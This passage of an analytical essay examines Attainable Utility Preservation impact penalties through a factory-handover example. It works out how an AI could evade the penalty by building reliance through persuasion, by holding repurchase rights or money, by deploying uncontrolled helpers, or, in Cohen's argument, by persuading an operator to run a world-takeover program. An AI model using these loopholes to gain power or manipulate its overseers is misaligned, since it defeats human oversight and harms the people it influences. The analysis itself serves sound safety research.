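With γ at 0.996 and η at 0.01, the score is 0.714 for owners who don't yet follow any of the AI's advice. That is 0.214 higher than with no factory, because the AI could win the owners over in time. As reliance grows from 0 to 1, the score rises by only another 0.086. So AUP mostly penalizes the AI for giving a factory to people it could learn to influence, and much less for actually influencing them.

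If reliance fades by 9% per step, the score is 0.529 instead, close to the 0.53 of the running example. The score therefore depends more on whether people drift back to their own judgment than on how much they trust the AI on the first day.

Under the stepwise baseline, the first cultivating message adds about 0.0009 to the score. At the default λ of 0.67, the penalty for it is about 0.0008. In Oberman's example with the same discount factor, the message would bring the AI a net gain of 2.4 in approval. The designers would need a λ of about 2,000 to outweigh that gain, and no AI would build a factory for a task reward of 1 at that setting.

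Taking small steps doesn't by itself help the AI avoid the penalty. Each message that cultivates reliance raises the attainable score a little, no goal's score falls, and the increases add up to the same total however finely the AI divides them. Small steps do help if the designers ignore small changes, for example because the AI learned its scores by trial and error and they are accurate to only two decimal places. Every message would then escape the penalty, and the reliance would accumulate unnoticed.

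Still, AUP does better here than a check on what each message makes people do. Oberman points out that a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was about to do, which such a check would miss. AUP detects the reliance because the message improves what later messages could achieve.

Rollouts help to catch an AI that changes the locks early, but they can hide the owners' growing reliance on its advice. If the AI compares its scores after 20 steps of silence and reliance fades by 9% per step, only 15% of any increase in reliance is left when the scores are compared.

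AUP's penalty also depends on the baseline. Plain answers can build reliance, although Oberman assumes they don't. The driver stopped checking the directions because they were usually right. If the baseline is silence, AUP penalizes the AI for being a good adviser. If the baseline is the plain answer, as Overman and Bayati's approach would allow, AUP penalizes only the reliance the AI builds beyond what that answer would build.

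### How persuasive AI advice has been

None of this shows how large *p* is for a real AI talking to real people. The most thorough comparison with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

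| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves and prepared for about eight hours. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed. This cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. A company could copy this limit by having its AI adviser send short notes.

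The fourth experiment is closer to a decision about assets, because after a conversation people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of the AI's persuasive effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. These results fit an adviser whose influence disappears unless it keeps talking. They are less reassuring if the owners can't reverse a decision, because a manager who is convinced for only one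 afternoon can still sign a contract to rebuild the production line.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something more like a long working relationship. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by the equivalent of 21 points.

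If we read these shifts as channel strengths, the AI would gain 0.003 from the factory through covert argument and 0.063 through an open conversation. This reading is loose, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion about economic policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power measured in studies hasn't shown up in the real world.

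A factory's owners ask its AI adviser about the very decisions it might try to influence. The adviser may also know more about the plant than they do and have a record of being right. But the owners may be harder to persuade, because their own money is at stake, several of them may have to agree, and they know their business. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Neither study included people deciding how to run something they owned, or an adviser they had worked with for months. Neither tested whether people could be persuaded to grant the sort of odd request that most random goals would require.

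In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) study a choice instead of an opinion. They had 2,012 people pick an e-book through a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the products were sponsored. This is a little closer to choosing what a factory makes, but still very different from it.

Owners can reduce the AI's influence through its advice by finding out what it is trying to achieve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each, while a simpler label had little effect. So telling managers that the AI is pushing for tiles would probably help much more than reminding them that it is an AI.

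This also makes *p* hard to measure. An assessor could pick settings at random, have the AI argue for them over several months, and compare the managers' choices with those at a similar plant without an adviser. But the managers would have to consent to receiving some arbitrary advice, and knowing that some of it was arbitrary would make them harder to persuade. The test would therefore tend to underestimate *p*.

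## Buying the asset back or paying for its output

An AI with no passwords and no influence over the managers may still have money, or work it can trade. It could then buy the factory, rent it for a week, or order a batch of tiles. Unlike using a leftover login, this uses up money the AI could have spent elsewhere. The AI also had the money before the factory existed, so the handover adds only what the money can do now that it couldn't do before.

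### What the option to buy is worth

For a goal *i*, let $b_i$ be the amount that controlling the factory would add to the AI's attainable score, and $m_i$ the amount that the best other use of the same money would add. Attainable scores assume the best plan for each goal, so in the calculation the AI buys only when buying is the better plan. The option to buy therefore adds

$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[\max(0,\; b_i - m_i)\right]$$

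Suppose the company would leave the factory idle unless the AI bought it, and the AI has no other channel. Controlling the factory adds 0.30 on average, as before, and spending the purchase price on something else would add 0.25. The average difference is 0.05. The option to buy is worth at least that much, because replacing the negative differences with zeros can't lower the average.

The option to buy the factory can be worth much more than this minimum. Suppose there are only two goals, and the factory would add 0.6 on one and nothing on the other, while the money would add 0.25 on both. The averages are still 0.30 and 0.25, so the minimum is 0.05. The AI would buy the factory for the first goal, gaining 0.35, and keep its money for the second, gaining nothing. The average gain is 0.175, over three times the minimum.

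For the four-setting factory, the result depends on what else is for sale at the same price.

| What the same money could buy instead | What that adds on average | What the option to buy the factory adds |
|---|---|---|
| An identical factory | 0.30 | 0 |
| A factory that can't make pipes | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Something worth 0.25 on every goal | 0.25 | 0.144 |
| A farm with three possible crops | 0.25 | 0.177 |
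| Nothing useful | 0 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the AI's factory is never worse than the alternative, so the gain is exactly the minimum. The farm's crops have random values unrelated to those of bricks or tiles, so the farm gives the AI another option, and it can pick whichever asset better suits its goal.

The first row probably describes most ordinary factories. An AI that could afford to buy the factory could usually pay another contractor to build a similar one. The channel matters for assets that are hard to replace, such as a plant with the only kiln permit in the region or an online service with a million users.

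The option is worth less when the price is higher. If the AI could gain 0.5 on every goal by spending the money elsewhere, rather than 0.25, the option's value falls from 0.144 to 0.048. If the AI could instead do the company's accounts in exchange, losing only 0.05 on its other plans, it would gain 0.264, provided that no other factory owner would accept the same deal.

An AI that can't afford to buy the factory may be able to rent it. Twenty steps of use provide 7.7% of the benefit of permanent control. If the rent for those steps is also 7.7% of the purchase price, the option to rent is worth about 0.011 in the third row of the table. Commissioning a batch of tiles is similar, except that the owners see each order and can turn down strange ones. They would presumably make extra tiles for anyone who paid, but might refuse to fire the kilns empty.

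### Giving the factory away or selling it

In the cases so far, the AI already had money. If it sells the factory instead of giving it away, the sale supplies the money. Suppose the company pays a sum that the AI can spend freely and that would add 0.25 to its attainable utility for any goal. The AI then keeps, as cash, five sixths of the 0.30 it would have gained by keeping the factory. At the default λ of 0.67, the penalty for the finished sale is about 0.34, compared with 0.40 for keeping the factory and zero for giving it away.

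If the AI can also buy the factory back at the same price, it does better still, because for each goal it can choose the factory or the money, whichever is worth more.

| Arrangement | AI's average gain |
|---|---|
| Gives the factory away and has no money | 0 |
| Sells it to owners who will never sell it back | 0.25 |
| Keeps it and can't find a buyer | 0.30 |
| Sells it and can buy it back at the same price | 0.39 |
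| Keeps it and could sell it at that price | 0.39 |

The last two rows are equal. A sale that the AI can reverse at the same price does not affect its attainable scores, even though the deed, keys and staff have changed.

These figures assume that the AI gets the money. A construction firm that uses an AI to build factories would normally collect the payment itself. If the AI can't spend from the firm's account, the sale scores the same as a gift. If the AI has a one-in-ten chance of getting the payment spent as its goal requires, the sale adds about 0.025.

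### Why a right to buy back defeats the transfer

Accountants also have to decide whether a deal counts as a sale, since a firm could otherwise report revenue from goods it means to take back. IFRS 15, the international standard on revenue, sets the rule. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1905* (2016) brought the standard into EU law, and a 2023 regulation has since replaced that regulation. Under the 2016 text, if the seller has a right or an obligation to repurchase the asset, "a customer does not obtain control of the asset", even if the customer physically has it. The seller must treat the deal as a lease if the repurchase price is below the original price, and as a loan if it is equal or higher. The comparison must account for the time value of money.

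The standard's reason is that such a customer has limited ability to direct the asset's use and take the remaining benefits. A company that may have to return the factory next year would be unwise to refit a line for roof slates, so it lacks some of the residual control that a real transfer should give it.

AUP reaches a similar result but gives more weight to the price, which in the accounting rule determines only whether the deal is a lease or a loan. If the AI gives the factory away but keeps a right to reclaim it for one dollar, its average gain is almost the full 0.30. If reclaiming the factory would take a sum worth 0.25 of the AI's own money, the right is worth 0.144. If the price is too high to be worth paying for any goal, the right adds nothing.

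A repurchase right can be harmful even if its deadline is short. A one-dollar right that lasts for 20 steps is worth 0.30 until it lapses, because using it once brings permanent control, whereas 20 steps of access to the controls are worth 0.023 because the access then ends. Under the accounting rule, the seller records the sale when the option lapses unexercised, and an assessor should consider the transfer unfinished until then. The standard also covers agreements to repurchase a substantially identical asset, or a larger one that contains the original, so an assessor should be just as suspicious of a clause entitling the AI to "an equivalent plant".

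Without such a right, the AI can only make an offer. If the owners would accept with probability *q*, and a refusal leaves the AI no worse off, the option to buy is worth *q* times the earlier figure. With a *q* of 0.2, the gain falls from 0.144 to 0.029, about the same as the gain from a channel strength of 0.1. Better arguments might raise *q*, but that influence counts as persuasion.

The owners' power to refuse matters less when the offer is very generous. IFRS 15 reflects this in its rules for put options, which let the *customer* make the seller buy the asset back. If the repurchase price is below the original price but the customer still has a significant economic incentive to use the option, the seller must treat the deal as a lease. One sign of such an incentive is a repurchase price well above the expected market value. Similarly, an AI able to offer the owners three times what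 the factory is worth has a *q* close to 1. Its limit is then the cost of overpaying, which is larger the more other uses the AI has for the money.

### Can an AI own a factory?

An AI can't buy the asset back or pay for its output in its own name, at least in the United States. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that current US law doesn't recognize AI systems as legal persons with rights and duties of their own. Four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws to keep it that way, mainly by preventing judges from deciding otherwise. A more specific bill in the Ohio General Assembly would deny AI systems any recognition as owners of property, including financial accounts, and bar them from serving as company managers. It was not among the four laws in force by September 2026.

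An AI could pay a person to buy the factory and follow its instructions. But the person could keep the factory for themselves, and the AI would have no standing to sue. This arrangement is therefore less reliable than ownership, though perhaps reliable enough if the AI pays the person monthly.

A company is a better vehicle because the law already lets companies own things. AI Frontiers notes that the four state laws don't settle whether software may run one. Delaware is considering a new type of business for this purpose, the Artificial Intelligence Company. Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai, the firm leading the project, wrote in Fortune (2026) that such a company could "hold and dispose of property" at its AI agent's direction. On November 19, Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the proposal was still a draft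 and had not been introduced in the legislature. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to the governor in October asking for documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose "machine corporations" and want natural persons to stay in control.

Under the June text of the bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the AI agent manages the business, and the company may do whatever is necessary or convenient for its stated purpose. A company whose purpose is making building materials could therefore buy the factory on the agent's decision alone. But the company has exactly one *member*, a person or an ordinary Delaware entity, who supplies the starting cash. The agent may decide to pay out profits, but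 only to the member. The member can change the agent's training or dissolve the company at will, and receives anything left after the debts are paid.

So the AI could use the factory for as long as the member allowed it. If the AI began pursuing a goal of its own and the member took 100 steps to notice and shut the company down, the AI would get about a third of the benefit of permanent control. The draft also requires applicants to be technically able to terminate their agent, which protects the owners only if the agent can't prevent the termination.

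### Can it earn and spend?

In practice, AI agents can do both on a small scale. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The first phase went badly enough that Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius for the vending business. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. With newer models and better tools, the business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that it largely eliminated money-losing weeks. In April 2026 an agent called Luna began running Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Quinn writes that Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Both are real businesses, but neither is likely to save enough to buy a brickworks soon.

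Payment companies have meanwhile built ways for agents to handle money:

- PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from Ant International that agents can use to move money within set permissions.
- Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets firms accept payment from agents, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026).
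- Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, expects Mastercard's "Pay for Machines" to speed up a rise in purchases by agents that is already under way.
- An experimental Visa wallet lets a cardholder vouch for an agent, which then earns stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) by doing creative tasks online. Faisal (2026), in *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins*, writes that the aim is for ordinary people to earn an income from their agents' work.

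Most of the money an AI could use to buy back an asset or pay for its output belongs to somebody else. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that an agent needs permission to spend a firm's money rather than money of its own. Who owns the money matters for liability but has little effect on an attainable utility score, which depends on what the AI could do with the money. A spending limit lowers the score only if the bank, or somebody else, enforces it.

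Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that can pay. The factory's owners could similarly require staff to approve every unusual order, which would lower *q* without losing them many customers.

### When the channel is open

A repurchase right that the AI can exercise, or get someone to exercise for it, lets the AI gain from the factory whatever else the contract says. So does a large payment that the AI can spend without approval, if the factory offers something that money couldn't already buy. In either case, an assessor should add the gain to the AI's score, based on all the money the AI could raise and not just its current balance. Having to earn the money first reduces the gain only moderately. If earning it takes 100 steps, the gain falls from 0.144 to 0.096.

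The AI cannot buy the factory back or pay for its output if it needs a person's approval to spend or earn money and that person would refuse, or if the owners would reject any offer it could make. Even when the AI can buy the factory, this adds nothing to its attainable utility if equivalent factories were already for sale at the same price, however rich the AI is.

For a typical AI builder in the United States in late 2026, buying back a whole factory is mostly theoretical. The AI can't hold the title, the Delaware company doesn't exist yet, and the sums agents handle in these experiments are far too small. An agent with a payment account can already order some of the factory's output, but this adds little if other suppliers make the same bricks. A codebase needs more care because an agent could pay for a licence or subscription online without anyone registering a deed.

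## Influence that serves only the AI's assigned goal

Leftover passwords, persuasive skill and money raise an AI's attainable scores because they would help with many goals. But an AI can also influence a factory's owners in a way that helps only with the goal its designers assigned to it. This influence barely raises a penalty based on random goals, so an AI can have a low penalty while largely deciding what the factory makes.

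Suppose the AI works for a construction firm that also sells glaze for tiles. Its assigned goal gives 0.5 to an idle site, 0.3 to bricks, 0.8 to tiles and 0.4 to pipes. During construction, the AI convinces the factory's future owners to make tiles. They do so every day from then on, and the AI could not later persuade them to change. The AI's attainable score on its assigned goal rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same 0.30 gain it would have had from running the factory itself.

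The signed average over random goals stays at zero, as it does whenever the owners settle on a product that the AI can't change. The tiles do affect the absolute and increase-only changes, but those changes would be the same if the owners had chosen tiles without help.

Adding the assigned goal to the auxiliary set doesn't solve this. Among 30 random goals, its gain of 0.30 would raise the average by only about 0.01, far less than the noise from sampling so few goals.

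A comment under *Towards a New Impact Measure* points out that AUP's ideal action is extremely useful for the assigned goal and useless for every other goal. The penalty doesn't discourage such actions. That is welcome when the action is a small improvement in efficiency, but it also means AUP permits a persuasive argument that is useful only for selling tiles.

Turner's theorem offers little protection against this kind of influence. Under the theorem, an action that gains such influence must also change the AI's prospects on some other goal. But another commenter showed that this other goal can be one that rewards the AI for having taken that action, and a sample of 30 goals would almost never include it.

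### An argument for running one program

The critic who described the ideal case later developed it into an argument against AUP. The critic appears to be Michael Cohen, since they mention finding a mistake in an early draft of BoMAI, a design for a confined AI described in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019).

Turner asked why winning people's trust wouldn't also help an AI with its other goals, and so raise the penalty. Cohen answered that the AI could commit in advance to using that trust for one purpose. It would put all its effort into persuading its operator to run a particular program, which would then take over the world and maximize the assigned reward. If the AI chose its arguments well, they wouldn't make it easier to persuade the operator to run any other program, so its scores on other goals would stay about the same.

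Turner doubted that trust works this way, and replied that a takeover would surely raise the other scores because the AI would be much safer from shutdown. In the factory example, this reply works if the handover makes shutdown less likely. In the 2018 version of AUP, every goal scores zero once the AI is off. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance that the owners would switch the AI off after the handover, but they are now so pleased with their tiles that they will certainly keep it running. Its average score then rises from 0.45 to 0.50. This increase of 0.05 is larger than the 0.03 that a one-in-ten channel adds, so the penalty does reflect the AI's new security.

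Attainable utility preservation wouldn't register the owners' protection if they kept the AI only while it supported tiles. An AI that switched to another goal would lose that protection, so having it wouldn't raise the AI's scores on other goals. Cohen made the point more generally, arguing that the new program could hold the AI's other scores down by just enough to cancel any gains.

Turner relied on *intent verification*, a test from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, for such cases. In its simplest form, the test adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't improve the AI's prospects on its assigned goal compared with doing nothing. Utilities in the post never exceed 1, so the added penalty rules the action out. The test targets steps that an AI would take only to reduce its impact penalty.

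But arguing for tiles passes this test, because every good argument improves the AI's prospects on its assigned goal. Telling the owners to ignore the AI's future advice would fail the test if it had no effect on how many tiles they make. If the owners might otherwise waver, though, telling them this protects tile production and also passes.

Cohen also thought that intent verification might be enough for safety without AUP. If so, showing that the two are safe together would reveal little about AUP. Turner replied only that the post gives an exact mathematical criterion for the test. The post does not claim that AUP is safe for artificial general intelligence.

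Turner and Cohen also disagreed about how finely to divide the AI's behaviour into actions. Suppose that halfway through a meeting, while the factory is still idle, the AI has the owners' attention and a 0.5 chance of talking them into any given setting. By the end, they will listen only to arguments for tiles. If the whole meeting counts as one action, this temporary influence doesn't affect the AI's scores. If each sentence counts separately, the scores rise by 0.15 on average and then fall again, and any penalty that counts increases will include the rise. Turner thought that real actions are fine-grained enough to avoid the problem. Cohen accepted that small actions would fix it, but objected that an argument for AUP's safety that leaves out the size of actions must have a gap somewhere, even if it seemed as solid as Cohen's own draft once had.

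### A helper its maker doesn't control

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his example, a robot on a grid earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. A single auxiliary goal rewards the first visit by any robot to a red button, which is eight moves from where the robot starts. The short route to the blue button passes one move from the red button, so taking it would increase the robot's attainable score on the auxiliary goal. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, for example, the score would rise from 0.43 to 0.90. A strong penalty on changes to this score therefore makes the robot take a long, winding corridor instead.

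The first robot can also assemble a helper from parts lying nearby, send it along the short route and stay where it is. When the helper passes the red button, the first robot's score is still 0.43. The score depends on what the *first* robot could get if it began pursuing the red button, and that robot would still need eight moves to get there. The calculation doesn't account for what would happen if the helper changed goals as well.

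This works only if the first robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper still obeyed an order such as "go south", the first robot could have the red button pressed in one move, and its score would rise to 0.90.

Armstrong argues that to add the helper's own options to the penalty, the designers would first have to define what counts as a helper, and a helper needn't have a mind. A boulder rolling past the red button can't turn towards it because of its momentum, and a simple robot can't because of its programming. It is hard to find a principle that counts one as a helper and not the other.

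AUP does restrict what the helper does, though not what it could do, if the red button lies on the short route. The first robot's score then rises as the helper approaches the button, because the first robot could wait for the helper to press it. Similarly, when the factory's owners make tiles, the absolute change reflects the tiles but not how the owners came to make them.

The best helper for the AI depends on which changes the penalty counts. If it counts only increases, the AI does best with a helper it can't command. If it counts only decreases, the AI does best with an obedient one, because giving its only legs to an independent helper would reduce its own abilities. If it counts both, the AI does best with partial control, which Armstrong compares to getting rid of your cash while keeping a bank card. This resembles the earlier result that an AI penalized for absolute change can lower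 its penalty by keeping some influence over the owners.

An earlier post, *Appendix*, shows more clearly that such a helper can become powerful. In its example world, alcoves permanently give any robot the ability to teleport. The penalty keeps the first robot two moves away from the alcoves, but a helper can walk straight in. The helper can keep the first robot's score constant, for example by promising it a service that it never requests. A commenter under TurnTrout's 2018 post had imagined a similar case, in which a powerful agent pursues the assigned goal but would switch to another if the AI asked.

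These are worked examples with one auxiliary goal each, not experiments. Armstrong concedes that a large set of auxiliary goals would put many more constraints on a helper, but expects a capable AI to satisfy them. The AI also only needs a smaller penalty than it would get for doing the job itself, not a penalty of zero. One reader doubted that a helper would be very powerful if it had to keep its maker's scores level. Armstrong answered that the helper has the same goal as its maker but is only mildly constrained, because the penalty depends on its maker's abilities, not its own.

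His more general diagnosis applies even without a helper. AUP's scores depend on what the AI could do in the future, so the AI can lower them by restricting its own future actions. A robot that somehow prevented itself from turning while it walked could pass right beside the red button without a penalty. Similarly, an AI could keep the factory but permanently fix its controls so that it makes tiles and can't be stopped. The AI could then get only tiles whatever its goal, so the signed average would be zero, even though its score on the assigned goal would still have risen by 0.30.

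### Are owners like helpers?

The AI doesn't control the owners, just as it doesn't control Armstrong's helper, and its attainable scores take their responses as given. If the owners will make tiles whatever the AI says, they count the same in the calculation as a machine that makes tiles.

Armstrong stresses that the AI should set the helper's program early and make it hard to change. Otherwise the AI could reprogram the helper for some other goal, and the AI's attainable scores would reflect this. Human owners have no program to set in this way, and an AI persuasive enough to sell them on tiles could probably sell them on something else too. The penalty therefore does reflect general skill at persuasion. If the AI had even a three-in-ten chance of talking the owners into any other setting, the signed average would be 0.09, three times the figure in the running example.

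Some arguments, however, support only one conclusion. If the AI truthfully tells the owners that roofers across the region are running out of tiles, this gives them a reason to make tiles but not pipes. The owners may then sign a ten-year supply contract that keeps them making tiles after they have forgotten the argument. Such a contract is the closest equivalent to locking a helper's program, so an assessor should check who suggested any long-term commitments made around the time of the handover.

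Without a contract, the owners can change their minds. Suppose that at each step there is a chance *c* that they reconsider and pick a setting for reasons unrelated to the AI's goal, and then stay with it. For this assigned goal, the four settings average 0.5, so the AI's gain lasts only until they reconsider. Its average gain per step is

$$0.30\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-c)}$$

With γ at 0.996, the gain falls from 0.30 to 0.086 if *c* is 0.01, and to 0.24 if *c* is 0.001. The AI could try to renew its influence whenever the owners wavered, but if they saw in their accounts that bricks were selling better, they would have a reason to stop making tiles, which a programmed helper would not have. So the analogy between the owners and a programmed helper is strongest when tiles are a reasonable choice for the owners, and weakest when the assigned goal requires something that would ruin them.

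### Using the assigned goal as the auxiliary goal

Turner's remedy was to measure only the AI's ability to achieve its assigned goal. The 2018 post had already mentioned this as a special case, and Turner developed it near the end of *Reframing Impact*. An AI seeks power to do better at its assigned goal. It might find a trick that leaves its other scores unchanged, but any improvement in its ability to achieve that goal would change the score being measured.

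The final version of the reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\left(0,\;\mathbb{E}\,V_R(s_a)-\mathbb{E}\,V_R(s_\varnothing)\right)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here *R* is the assigned goal, and $V_R(s)$ is the score the AI could attain on it from state *s*. The state after the AI acts is $s_a$, and the state after it does nothing is $s_\varnothing$. The numerator is how much more the AI could get in the future by acting than by doing nothing. It leaves out immediate reward because Turner wanted to penalize growth in the AI's power, not its success at the task. It also leaves out decreases in the attainable score, for reasons related to one-off opportunities such as delivering a factory.

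The denominator is what the AI would lose on its assigned goal by doing nothing for one step. Earlier versions divided by the whole attainable score, so the penalty for a given gain shrank as the AI became more powerful. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already the best choice, so the AI does nothing.

Turner tested this formula in the off-switch gridworld. The agent disabled its switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the earlier model-free version did so at any λ up to 1. Turner proposed choosing λ by starting with a large value and lowering it slowly until the AI does something reasonably useful. This is safe as long as the penalty for a catastrophic plan is much larger, perhaps ten times larger, than the penalty for the most impactful plan the designers would want.

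The remedy doesn't fully deal with Armstrong's helper. Turner argued that a helper that kept the new penalty at zero would also have to stop the AI from getting better at its assigned goal, so the AI would have little reason to build one. Armstrong pointed out in private correspondence that the AI incurs no penalty while it does nothing, so once a helper exists, the AI can do nothing forever and let the helper work. Turner credits another reader with the idea that the AI could also make building the helper look no better than pausing. Turner largely agreed that an AI able to restrict its own future actions could undermine AUP, and wondered whether some design would remove its reason to do so. No other improvement had solved the problem, which Turner took as some, but not strong, evidence that it was hard.

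### Captured owners and satisfied customers

The remedy has a more immediate drawback for handovers. Suppose one company ordered a tile factory because it wanted to make tiles, while another wanted to make bricks until the AI persuaded it not to. Both companies now make tiles every day, and the AI's score on its assigned goal has risen by 0.30 in each case.

| Arrangement | Signed average over random goals | Change on the assigned goal |
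|---|---|---|
| Owners wanted tiles and make them | 0 | +0.30 |
| Owners wanted bricks, and the AI talked them into tiles | 0 | +0.30 |
| Owners make bricks as they planned | 0 | −0.20 |
| AI keeps the factory, fixed to make only tiles | 0 | +0.30 |
| AI keeps the factory and can choose any setting | +0.30 | +0.30 |

Random goals flag only the last row, while the assigned goal flags every row in which the factory makes or could make tiles, including the one where the AI has done its job well. Turner's method of choosing λ requires the penalty to be much larger for the bad plan than for the good one, but here the two penalties are equal.

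Comparing scores at the moment of the advice would help. If the first company already plans to make tiles, the AI's recommendation changes nothing. If the second plans to make bricks, the recommendation raises the AI's score on its assigned goal from 0.3 to 0.8. But honest advice from an AI that has noticed a shortage of tiles would produce the same 0.5 rise. And if the AI persuaded the second company before the company ordered the factory, the company would already plan to make tiles, and the later comparison would show no change.

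Measuring the owners' power as Heitzig and Potham do wouldn't necessarily distinguish the two companies either. Both could still make bricks if they tried, so both have 2 bits of power, even though the AI has changed what the second company tries to do.

### Objections from Krakovna and Shah

Victoria Krakovna objected to the new formula in the comments on the sequence, arguing that an impact penalty is useful because the assigned goal is usually a poor guide to what people want. Random goals have a decent chance of covering outcomes that people care about, but the assigned goal leaves out whatever the designers forgot. If the factory's kilns polluted the neighbours' wells without affecting tile production, the new penalty wouldn't count the pollution.

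Krakovna's example was an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The formula would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks, but not for causing a pandemic, because only the reading makes it better at its job. She therefore expected this version to do badly on SafeLife, unlike the version with a separate auxiliary goal.

Krakovna also suspected that the formula sets the task and the penalty directly against each other, so that the AI would either do nothing or pursue its goal without restraint, depending on λ. The factory example supports this. The fraction is about 1 for whichever action most improves the AI's future prospects, so the AI receives a one-time penalty of about λ for winning the owners over. It then gains 0.30 at every step, which adds up to about 75 with γ at 0.996, so it will go ahead unless λ is above about 75.

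Suppose the AI could instead persuade them to make tiles on half of all days and leave the plant idle on the others. This would halve both the gain and the penalty, so no value of λ would make the AI prefer this moderate option. It would still prefer full tile production when λ is below 75 and no influence when λ is above 75.

To test for this, Krakovna proposed an environment where an AI can put a strawberry on a plate, put it there and also take over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first behaviour, but changing λ might only switch the AI between the other two.

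Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the power theorems, raised a different problem. An AI that predicts everything correctly never becomes more able to achieve its own goal, because its attainable score already includes whatever it will later do. If the AI knows it can win over the owners tomorrow, its score today already includes nearly all of that tile production. The formula still penalizes the AI because it compares the AI's plan with doing nothing for a step. But Shah thought this penalty was no longer a good proxy for power, and amounted to telling the AI to pursue its goal but not in the long term. Shah preferred random goals, which seemed to track power well except in very strange situations or when an AI deliberately looks for loopholes.

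Shah also questioned whether the penalty would protect people's ability to pursue their own goals, even if it stopped the AI from getting better at its goal. It would do so only if both abilities depend on how much power the AI has. Shah doubted that the penalty would keep the AI's power low unless the penalty was strong enough to make the AI do nothing.

Turner conceded that the new version would do badly on SafeLife and was "wildly inappropriate" for problems of that kind, and that Shah and others had given good arguments that the equations didn't work as well as hoped. Turner remained slightly more optimistic about using the assigned goal for a superintelligent AI, since such an AI could get around the random-goal penalty by holding its auxiliary scores constant. Turner also thought there might be a better way to express the underlying idea of pursuing a goal without becoming more able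 to pursue it.

### The manager told not to raise capacity

Shah found that idea hard to understand even in words, because pursuing a goal over time usually means putting yourself in a better position to achieve it. Turner answered with the example of telling a factory manager to make lots of paperclips this month, but that you will fire anyone who increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also contrasted making ten paperclips a day with making ten a day while controlling a conglomerate that could make millions. The output is the same, but only the second plan involves a large gain in power.

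Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because it names capacity and upgrades, which people already understand. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy a second factory, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to better steel to reduce defects. He also asked about propaganda that gets other people to hand over their paperclips. It is even less clear what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and hoped to return to them, but still felt the idea had some merit.

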